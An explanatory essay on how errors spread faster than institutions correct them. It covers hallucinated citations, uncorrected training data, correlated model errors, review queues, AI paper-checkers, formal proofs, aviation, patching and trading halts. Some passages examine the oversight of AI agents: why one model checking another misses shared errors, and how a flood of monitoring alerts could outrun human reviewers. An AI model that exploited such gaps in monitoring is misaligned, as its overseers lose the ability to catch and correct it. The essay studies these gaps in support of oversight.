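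Once a fabricated reference is in print, it is unusually hard to stop other papers from citing it. A journal attaches a retraction notice to a faulty paper, but an invented paper has no page to attach one to, so every article that cites it needs its own correction. The invented title can also start to look real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear there because other papers cite them. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may copy such entries in good faith. The *Lancet* audit found that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

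### Corrected errors that stay in training data

A language model may be trained on the original version of a text but not on the correction. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Sébastien Gracia looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. The collection contained about 12,229 of them, nearly one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

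Models that answer from memory seldom identify retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether journals had retracted them. The models wrongly answered "no" in 82% to 88% of cases. When they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. They wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times across 34,070 sound articles, but a model that almost always answered "no" would get a similar result.

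Gracia tested models on official corrections to European Union law, which often change only a few words. The French text of one directive, for example, required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. He checked 2,082 corrections against a dataset for training legal models and found that 1,989 of the passages (95.5%) were still uncorrected. He then wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on serious corrections and put them to five models. Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the uncorrected version, 70 gave the corrected version and the rest gave neither. Only one answer included an admission of not knowing. The uncorrected version made up 45% of the answers that gave either version, and 19% of all answers.

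He also showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, and the four larger models usually picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time.

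This suggests that larger models can apply a correction if someone supplies it. But the labels made the task very easy because they almost stated the answer. They were also in the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels in the training data would work as well.

The study has more serious weaknesses. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and judging, and only one person, a law student, reviewed any of it, looking at a few examples. Six of the study's quality controls failed. One tested the matching of retracted papers and found only 25 of 30 cases correct, although a later check found 145 of 150 correct. Gracia also asked no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correcting, so the study can't show how often these models get EU law wrong anyway.

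The study also doesn't prove that uncorrected datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia expected a model trained on uncorrected legal texts to favour the erroneous wording more than the general model it was built from, but it didn't. He also has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool he used. But he registered his predictions in advance and published the failed controls. The counts of uncorrected texts are more convincing than the 45% figure because other researchers can repeat them on the same public datasets.

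For a model that answers from memory, uptake time lasts until the developer retrains it on corrected text. A model that can search may pick up a correction the day it appears, but only if it searches and the page it finds includes the notice.

### How AI errors spread differently from a bad paper

A faulty model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question, so it can mislead people who would never read or cite a faulty paper. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how researchers tested this by publishing information about an invented disease called bixonimania, which chatbots then told users was real. Three researchers in India cited the preprints about the disease as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (2026).

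The same article reports that more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information. If one in 10,000 of them received the same false answer, 4,000 people would read it in private conversations, where no other reader could point out the mistake and no journal could add a notice.

Not every error repeats in this way. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references, putting each request to each model three times. References that a model gave in only one of the three answers matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Most invented references therefore change from one answer to the next. Different users get different fabrications, so exposing one leaves the others uncorrected.

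### When different models make the same mistake

Models from different developers also share errors, which makes it less reliable to check one model with another. People often do this, and AI oversight increasingly relies on it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

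Models' errors also overlapped heavily in later tests. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough.

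Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what this means for checking. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both would accept 9.8%. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26 and the share both accept to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce that share further, to 6.8%.

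Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations within and across model families, using 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity rather than its written answer. With one method, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. An overseer choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who built it.

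Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, each must be wrong about one of the statements. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that checking for such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

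Fabricated references are an exception, because models rarely invent the same one. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles given by only one of the ten models matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those given by at least three. Comparing models therefore helps filter out invented details, although it also removes real but obscure papers. It works poorly for misconceptions that many models have learned from similar sources.

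### Errors that return as training data

Developers train models partly on open-access papers and web pages, so an error in one model's output can end up in the training data of the next. Zhao and colleagues warn of this loop, and parts of it are already visible. Fabricated references appear in open-access papers and in Google Scholar. Gracia found at least 124 passages of EU law with uncorrected errors in a large web dataset for training models, 113 of them on sites outside the EU's own.

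The evidence for the last step, in which a later model learns the error and repeats it, is weaker. A possible example is "Education Governance and Datafication", a non-existent work that appears repeatedly in reference lists under the names of two real researchers, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Later models could have learned it from papers that cite it. But Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises an analysis by Spennemann, who argues that models build such references from real authors, journals and keywords that often occur together. If so, a model could produce the same title without having seen it, and cleaning the training data would remove only some of the repeats.

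### How far one fix can reach

AI developers have one large advantage over journals, which can't find everyone who read a faulty paper. A developer that runs its own model can change the answers for all its users at once by updating the model or going back to an earlier version. In Naser's test, the share of references that failed to match a real work fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for the newer GPT-5-mini. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete reference and couldn't, although it still got authors and identifiers wrong.

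Newer models don't always do better. The rate for Anthropic's small models rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser's strict matching rule exaggerates all these figures, because it counts many slightly garbled references to real papers as failures. Under a looser rule, the changes are smaller but still go in opposite directions, with the OpenAI rate falling from 16.7% to 9.3% and the Anthropic rate rising from 19.2% to 22.8%.

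Redesigning the system may prevent invented references more reliably than waiting for a better model. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a system in which the model writes only a code for each source. Ordinary software checks that the code belongs to a real document and then inserts the full reference from a database, so the model cannot invent one.

The audits can't yet show how much such improvements have helped. CIDRAP reports that papers take about 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the early-2026 papers in the *Lancet* audit mostly reflect the tools authors used in mid-2025. A fix also helps only people who use the new version. Developers can't update copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and an author can still ask a chatbot for references with search turned off.

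Updating a model doesn't repair what people have already published with its help. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references his team found will remain in the literature however good the models become. Even when references are inserted from a database, a model can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate or biased citations of this kind a bigger problem than invented ones. Somebody has to read the source to find them, because a title search shows only that the source exists.

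## Working out whether corrections keep up with errors

An institution can correct errors faster every year and still fall behind if new errors appear even faster. Anyone choosing between correcting errors later and checking for them beforehand therefore needs to compare how many errors appear with how many get corrected. The comparison is simple, but the data for it are often poor.

### Errors coming in and going out

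Call an error live from the day of publication or release until its official correction. If $N_t$ is the number of live errors at the start of year $t$, $A_t$ the number that arrive during the year and $C_t$ the number that somebody corrects, then

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + A_t - C_t$$

A field that gains 1,000 errors a year and corrects 900 ends each year with 100 more uncorrected errors, even if it corrects each of those 900 within a week.

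When arrivals and corrections balance, the number of live errors settles at

$$N = A \times T$$

where $T$ is the average time from publication to correction. Take the imaginary journal that publishes 100 faulty papers every January and retracts 40 after one year, 30 after three and 30 after ten. The average is 4.3 years, so after its first decade the journal always has 430 live errors. It could get down to 215 by halving the delay, or by catching half of the faulty papers before publication.

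The balance depends on the journal correcting every error eventually. Suppose that each year it never retracts ten of the papers that would have taken longest to retract. The other 90 a year still settle at 330 live errors, but the neglected papers add ten more every year without limit. After 40 years the journal has 730 live errors, and 400 of them would remain even if it retracted the other papers faster.

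Counting errors doesn't measure the damage, because people rely on some errors much more than on others. A rough estimate for a single error is

$$\text{harm before correction} \approx \text{uses per day} \times \text{days to correction} \times \text{harm per use}$$

If ten doctors a day consult a faulty paper for three years, it misleads them about 11,000 times. A chatbot that gives the same bad advice 100,000 times a day reaches that number in under three hours. A correction time that would be excellent for a journal could therefore be far too slow for a popular AI system. This estimate assumes steady use, but papers usually collect most of their citations in the first few years, so a month saved early prevents more harm than a month saved later. If people go on using the error after the correction, the days until they adopt the correction have to be counted too.

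### Paper mills and retractions

Errors seem to be outrunning corrections most clearly in the output of paper mills. Richardson and colleagues merged experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products into a collection of 32,786 papers and estimated how fast the yearly numbers were growing:

| Type of paper | Time for the yearly number to double |
|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years |
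| Retracted papers | 3.3 years |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years |
| All papers | 15 years |

If both of the first two trends hold, the number of retracted papers for each suspected paper-mill product halves every

$$\frac{1}{1/1.5 - 1/3.3} = 2.75 \text{ years}$$

After ten years, the ratio would be about 8% of what it was at the start.

This ratio differs from the share of suspected paper-mill papers that have been retracted, because journals also retract papers that have nothing to do with paper mills. Richardson and colleagues measured that share separately and found that journals had retracted 8,589 of the 29,956 suspected papers the team could find in OpenAlex, or 28.7%. The team expects only around 25% of suspected paper-mill papers ever to be retracted. The share for a fixed list can hardly fall, so that forecast presumably includes newer and more numerous papers that journals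 are retracting less often.

The 1.5-year doubling time is the least reliable number in the table, because it covers only the papers specialists have found. Richardson (2025) acknowledges in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* that the collection has definite biases across fields and over time, and that there is no agreed definition of a paper mill. Specialists know the signs of a fake in cancer biology better than in most other fields, so the collection is a poor guide to fields that few people have searched.

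Detected fraud can also grow because people search harder for it. Suppose the true output of paper mills doubles every three years, and the fraction that specialists detect also doubles every three years. The number of detected papers then doubles every 1.5 years, as in the table. Retractions, which double every 3.3 years, would almost keep pace with the mills' true output. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may even have always been common and only now been noticed.

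The retraction figure has its own bias because the team grouped papers by year of publication. Recent papers have had less time to be retracted, so retractions may appear to grow more slowly than they do. In 2023, most retractions came in batches of more than ten, so a few publishers' decisions to retract many papers from a journal at once can also change the trend.

When fakes multiply this fast, even a journal that catches every one would seem to lag. If paper-mill output doubles every 1.5 years and journals retract every fake exactly two years after publication, this year's retractions will equal only 40% of this year's fakes. Cutting the delay to six months would raise that to 79%. With either delay, retractions would grow as fast as the fakes, but Richardson and colleagues found that they did not.

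About 21,400 suspected papers in the collection had not been retracted. This number is stronger evidence than the growth rates because it doesn't depend on how quickly the collection grew. Some of these papers may be genuine, but the collection also misses most of what paper mills publish.

Retractions per paper grow more slowly than the number of retractions, doubling every 5.6 years according to Venturini and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because the literature itself is growing. If retractions double every 3.3 years and all papers every 15, retractions per paper double every

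$$\frac{1}{1/3.3 - 1/15} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

The rest probably comes from different data. Venturini and colleagues used OpenAlex and papers from 1992 to 2021, while Richardson and colleagues took retractions directly from the Retraction Watch Database in March 2024. The world figure also combines countries with very different trends. In Venturini and colleagues' data, the rate for papers from China doubled every 3.5 years, while the rate for Germany fell over the three decades.

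The rate per paper is the better guide for a reader who wants to know the risk in a randomly chosen paper. An editor deciding how many investigators to hire needs the number of cases, because each case takes work no matter how many sound papers are published.

### How backlogs build up

Investigators' time usually sets the limit on how many errors an institution can correct. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, states the limit as

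$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of items that need review in a period, $L$ the time a proper review takes and $C$ the reviewers' available time. Five reviewers with 30 hours a week each can give 75 items two hours apiece. If 100 items arrive, the reviewers must leave 25 waiting or cut the time for each to an hour and a half.

Cutting the time spent on each review avoids a visible backlog but makes the reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An overseer who sees no backlog should therefore check whether the reviewers are rushing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known errors to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

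Delays grow sharply even before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. If reviewers can handle $\mu$ items a week and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \text{ weeks}$$

If a team can correct 50 errors a week and 45 arrive, an error is corrected on average about a day and a half after it arrives. At 49 arrivals a week the average delay is a week, and at 50 it grows without limit. A team that is never idle may look fully efficient, but it has no spare capacity to catch up after a bad week.

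Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe what a very bad week could do. In their hypothetical incident, monitoring software raises 5,000 alerts about a company's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If staff review 50 alerts a week, they need

$$\frac{5{,}000}{50} = 100 \text{ weeks}$$

The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic, which reported that its staff read about 50 records of agent activity in a week, after software had filtered the alerts. That is a normal workload and may be well below the maximum. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in an emergency but think it is unclear whether that would be enough. To finish within a week, the company would have to review alerts 100 times as fast, which would occupy 125 people full-time if each alert took an hour.

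Sorting the alerts helps if the company can tell which ones matter. Reviewers would finish the most urgent 5% in five weeks instead of up to 100, but a serious alert with a low ranking could wait nearly two years. The backlog may also grow. If the agents keep running and trigger 60 new alerts a week, reviewers who handle 50 fall ten further behind every week.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When alerts exceed it, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Training new reviewers takes time, so during an incident the company will usually have to reduce incoming alerts.

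### Slowing the arrival of errors

A company can pause its own agents, but a preprint server has less control over what people send it. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. The number nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

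On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation and decide what to expect of authors who use AI. She writes that before AI tools existed, producing a paper took so much work that most people stayed well below any limit moderators would have needed to enforce.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap failed, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen further without the cap.

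The cap is easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Four colleagues who write everything together could still post eight papers a month. The cap also holds back sound papers as much as faulty ones, so it gives moderators more time for each paper but doesn't improve the papers.

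An earlier arXiv rule targeted errors more directly. Since July 2026, authors have risked a year's suspension for submitting a paper with clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, according to CERN Courier (2026). The penalty gives authors a reason to check their work before submitting it, but only if they expect moderators to notice, and most fabricated references in past submissions got through.

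Fraudulent suppliers can also switch to another route when one is closed. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, an Indian business that guarantees publication in a list of journals for a fee. Scopus, a large research database, indexed 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later removed 13 of them. Some universities give credit only for papers in journals that such databases index. Scopus removed only 0.5% of its journals overall, so it had targeted the right ones, but it acted too slowly to stop the business. ARDA dropped the removed journals from its website and added others, and its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024. Scopus and its rival Web of Science each remove about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected paper-mill products.

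Closing a route may work better where a few people account for much of the problem. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns in the papers they accepted or submitted. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The team chose them partly because of those retractions, so the figures exaggerate what the journal could have known beforehand. Still, removing one compromised editor may prevent dozens of later investigations.

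### Letting AI look for errors

The same technology that floods moderators with papers can help check them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker looked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicted a table. After a second pass meant to remove false alarms, an average of 4.66 flags per paper remained, and 99.2% of papers had at least one.

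Most of the mistakes were minor, but some were serious. In a 2020 paper on optimal control, an invalid step in the probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Checking a paper cost less than $0.50, so the whole search cost under $1,250.

Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, which gives a precision of 83.2%. The expected number of false alarms per paper is then

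$$4.66 \times (1 - 0.832) \approx 0.8$$

Across all 2,500 papers, that comes to about 9,700 real mistakes and nearly 2,000 false alarms. Some of the false alarms had trivial causes. In one case, the software that converted the paper to text dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged a correct formula as wrong.

The precision may differ for a typical paper, because the 316 flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had found at least one potentially serious mistake. The researchers who built the tool also judged its results.

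To find out how many errors the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-authored. The checker found 60% of them. If it finds the same fraction of natural mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes and the checker misses 2.6 of them. That estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

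AI does worse on tests that use only errors serious enough to break a paper's argument. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted one such error into each of 713 copies of recent conference papers, using some papers twice. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, listing the right passage in its top three for 19.2% of the copies and in its top ten for 39.1%. At that rate, someone who checked the top ten passages in each of 100 papers would read 1,000 passages to find about 39 errors. Checking only the top three would mean reading 300 passages to find about 19 errors, which is less work per error but would miss about four-fifths of the errors.

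An AI reviewer's instructions also affect what it misses. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to an AI conference and had two models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. With the ordinary request, neither model caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a result, such as text saying that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

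The models' reviews could still sound thorough. Half of those written without access to the figures described figures anyway. The models gave papers average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, even in the group that human reviewers had clearly rejected, with an average score of 3.4. An editor who took a favourable AI review as evidence that somebody had checked the paper would often be wrong.

Alharbi tested two older open-weight models, and even GPT-5 is more than a year behind the best models of December 2026. Current systems probably catch more, so these percentages are poor estimates of what AI can do now. The effect of the instructions is more likely to last, because a request for a general review includes no instruction to verify anything.

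### When faster detection only moves the delay

A tool that finds more errors does little good if nobody has time to act on them. Suppose 1,000 new errors appear in a field every year. Readers report 200 of them, with no false alarms, and editors can decide 250 cases a year. An AI checker raises the number of real errors reported to 800 a year. At a precision of 83.2%, it also produces about 162 false alarms, and editors need as long to dismiss a false alarm as to confirm an error.

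| Each year | Readers only | AI checker, same editors | AI checker, four times the editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors reported | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| False alarms | 0 | 162 | 162 |
| Cases decided | 200 | 250 | 962 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 208 | 800 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 712 | 0 |
| Growth in live errors | 800 | 792 | 200 |

With the same editors, four times as many reported errors lead to only eight more corrections a year. The other reports join a backlog, which grows by nearly three years of work for each year the checker runs. Detection time falls, but decision time rises by almost as much. With four times as many editors, the checker prevents three-quarters of the growth in live errors.

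Journals have already faced this problem on a small scale. Researchers in women's health sent them detailed complaints about 891 papers, and the journals still hadn't decided on 628 of them when the study ended. AI could produce complaints like these for thousands of papers at once. The search in Bianchi and colleagues' study cost less than $1,250. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each flag it raised, checking them all would take about 2,900 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

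Faster detection can still help before editors catch up. Editors can choose the most serious of 800 errors to correct instead of whichever 200 happened to reach them, so the same number of corrections may prevent more harm. Readers also benefit if they can see a credible report while the case is open. Both advantages shrink as false alarms increase, because people learn to ignore warnings.

AI could take over some of the decisions too. Bianchi and colleagues asked their checker to repair 240 confirmed mistakes. It proposed fixes for 207, and 157 of those fixes were correct. An editor who accepted every proposal would repair about two-thirds of the mistakes and put 50 faulty corrections into the record. A second model could review the proposals, but different models often share errors, so its approval would be weaker evidence than an independent expert's.

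### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do almost all of the checking before publication. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Each step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. A small program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

This removes most of the limit set by reviewers' time. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI obtained a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all. Nobody needs to read it, because any mistakes the agents made along the way are harmless if the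 final proof passes the machine check.

But the program tests only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and that statement may not mean what people think it does. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally restricts the theorem to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is true and easy to prove, and the program accepts the proof. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions to find mistakes like this, though they are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading them takes far less work.

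After a computer has checked a proof, people still have to judge whether it credits earlier work and how much of the problem it solves. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. No proof checker could have caught that, because a step's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first. Nor could one determine how much of the original problem the theorem solves. The prize for the Yang–Mills problem also requires a proof that the theory has a "mass gap",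 a minimum energy for its particles, and that was still open in late November.

Few errors outside mathematics can be ruled out in this way. A proof checker can confirm that a statistical formula follows from its assumptions, but not that the patients in a trial existed. Engineers can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice to check a chatbot against. For most claims and AI systems, some errors will therefore get past prior checks, and people will have to find and correct them later.

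## What institutions that correct errors quickly do differently

Later correction can be very fast. Airlines have repaired thousands of aircraft over a weekend, and a futures exchange has stopped a crash with a five-second pause. Aviation, software security, financial markets and cryptography all have both fast and slow cases, and comparing the two helps show what speed depends on.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

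Aviation regulators learn about many errors before anyone dies. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause. The board has no earlier decision to defend, because it is the FAA that approves aircraft. The FAA can also ground them.

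All of this was in place when a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the FAA's response. Eight days after the crash, the agency issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond to the fault. It had already decided that Boeing must change the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

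In December, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. They expected a fix by July 2019. The committee reads the forecast as one crash every two years, which would make the chance of a crash in the next 97 days about 12%. But airlines had only 387 of the aircraft by March 2019, and scaling the risk to that fleet reduces the chance to about 1%. Waiting for the fix could therefore have looked reasonable if the one-in-100 assumption was right.

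It was probably far too optimistic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the same fault in a simulator, whereas FAA guidance assumes that pilots react in four. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of giving the FAA this result.

The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. By 12 March, regulators in China, Australia, Britain and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, while the FAA said it had no basis for doing so. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths, and described a part from the wreckage indicating that MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, three days after the second crash but 135 days after the first.

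The regulator, the aircraft and the law were the same after both crashes, so protected reports, independent investigators and the power to ground aircraft were not enough. The second crash added evidence of a pattern, and other countries had already acted. A later government review found that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The FAA wanted proof that the aircraft was unsafe, while the other regulators grounded it without waiting for that proof. The burden of proof also explains much of the difference between *The Lancet*'s fast and slow retractions.

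The FAA depended on Boeing for much of its information. HSToday reports that the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the Boeing staff who checked the company's compliance on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough. Whistleblowers started bringing safety concerns to the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2019, weeks after the second crash.

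Repairing the 737 MAX took much longer than grounding it. The FAA cleared it to return to service on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month review. The long repair cost airlines money but didn't endanger passengers, because the aircraft weren't flying them. In January 2024 the FAA acted sooner, grounding 171 aircraft of a related model within hours of an incident over Portland, Oregon.

An Airbus fault in 2025 shows how quickly a repair can reach every user. A JetBlue A320 suddenly lost altitude on 30 October, and on 28 November Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, issued an emergency order over a weakness that a software update had introduced. Airlines had until 30 November to fix about 6,000 aircraft. On newer ones they only had to reverse the update, which took a few hours at most, ch-aviation reports. Fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work at the start of December, according to FLYING's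 *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Regulators could ban unrepaired aircraft from flying, airlines knew where each one was, and an earlier version of the software was available.

### Patching software before attackers use the flaw

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and waits before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline limits how long the maker can take to decide what to do, because the flaw will become public even if the maker does nothing. Researchers who complained to journals about women's health trials set no such deadline, and the median wait for an outcome was 38 months.

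The company then issues a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but customers remain exposed until they install it. Verizon, a telecoms company, measures this delay in an annual report on data breaches. In the 2026 edition, the median time to patch rose by 11 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports a rise from 32 to 43 days but calls the figure a mean.

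Attackers now need hours rather than months to break in, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). That summary gives no median, so the figure may describe only the fastest attacks. But even if an attacker took a week, an organisation that patched in 43 days would be exposed for the other 36. Unlike a retraction notice, a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

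The median organisation also had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier. With more flaws arriving and each lasting longer, the backlog grew by a factor of about

$$1.5 \times \frac{43}{32} \approx 2$$

This estimate is rough because it treats a median as an average and assumes that organisations eventually fix every flaw. Still, a typical organisation may have had twice as many unpatched critical flaws as the year before.

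Attackers used software flaws to start 31% of breaches, more than any other method. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI-assisted attacks, but they expect new AI models to make the problem worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause*. The Center for Internet Security says some programmes that paid for reports of flaws, including one for the widely used tool cURL, closed because they couldn't handle the backlog.

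Automatic updates remove much of the delay, because a browser or phone can install a patch without waiting for its owner. They can also spread a mistake just as quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Sending the update to a small group first would have exposed the fault on far fewer machines.

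### Stopping markets automatically

Trading software can lose money faster than anyone can read a warning. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that stock exchanges therefore decide in advance when to stop trading, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

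On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", a large fund used a program to sell futures worth about $4.1 billion when traders were already nervous. The program took account of trading volume but not price. American regulators later reported that the selling began at 2:32 in the afternoon and that prices collapsed within minutes. At 2:45 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

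Individual shares had no equivalent of the five-second pause, and some sold for a cent. The market-wide halt never triggered because the overall fall didn't meet its conditions. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades after the close, and from June regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. The five-second pause had worked without anybody knowing the cause of the crash. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash.

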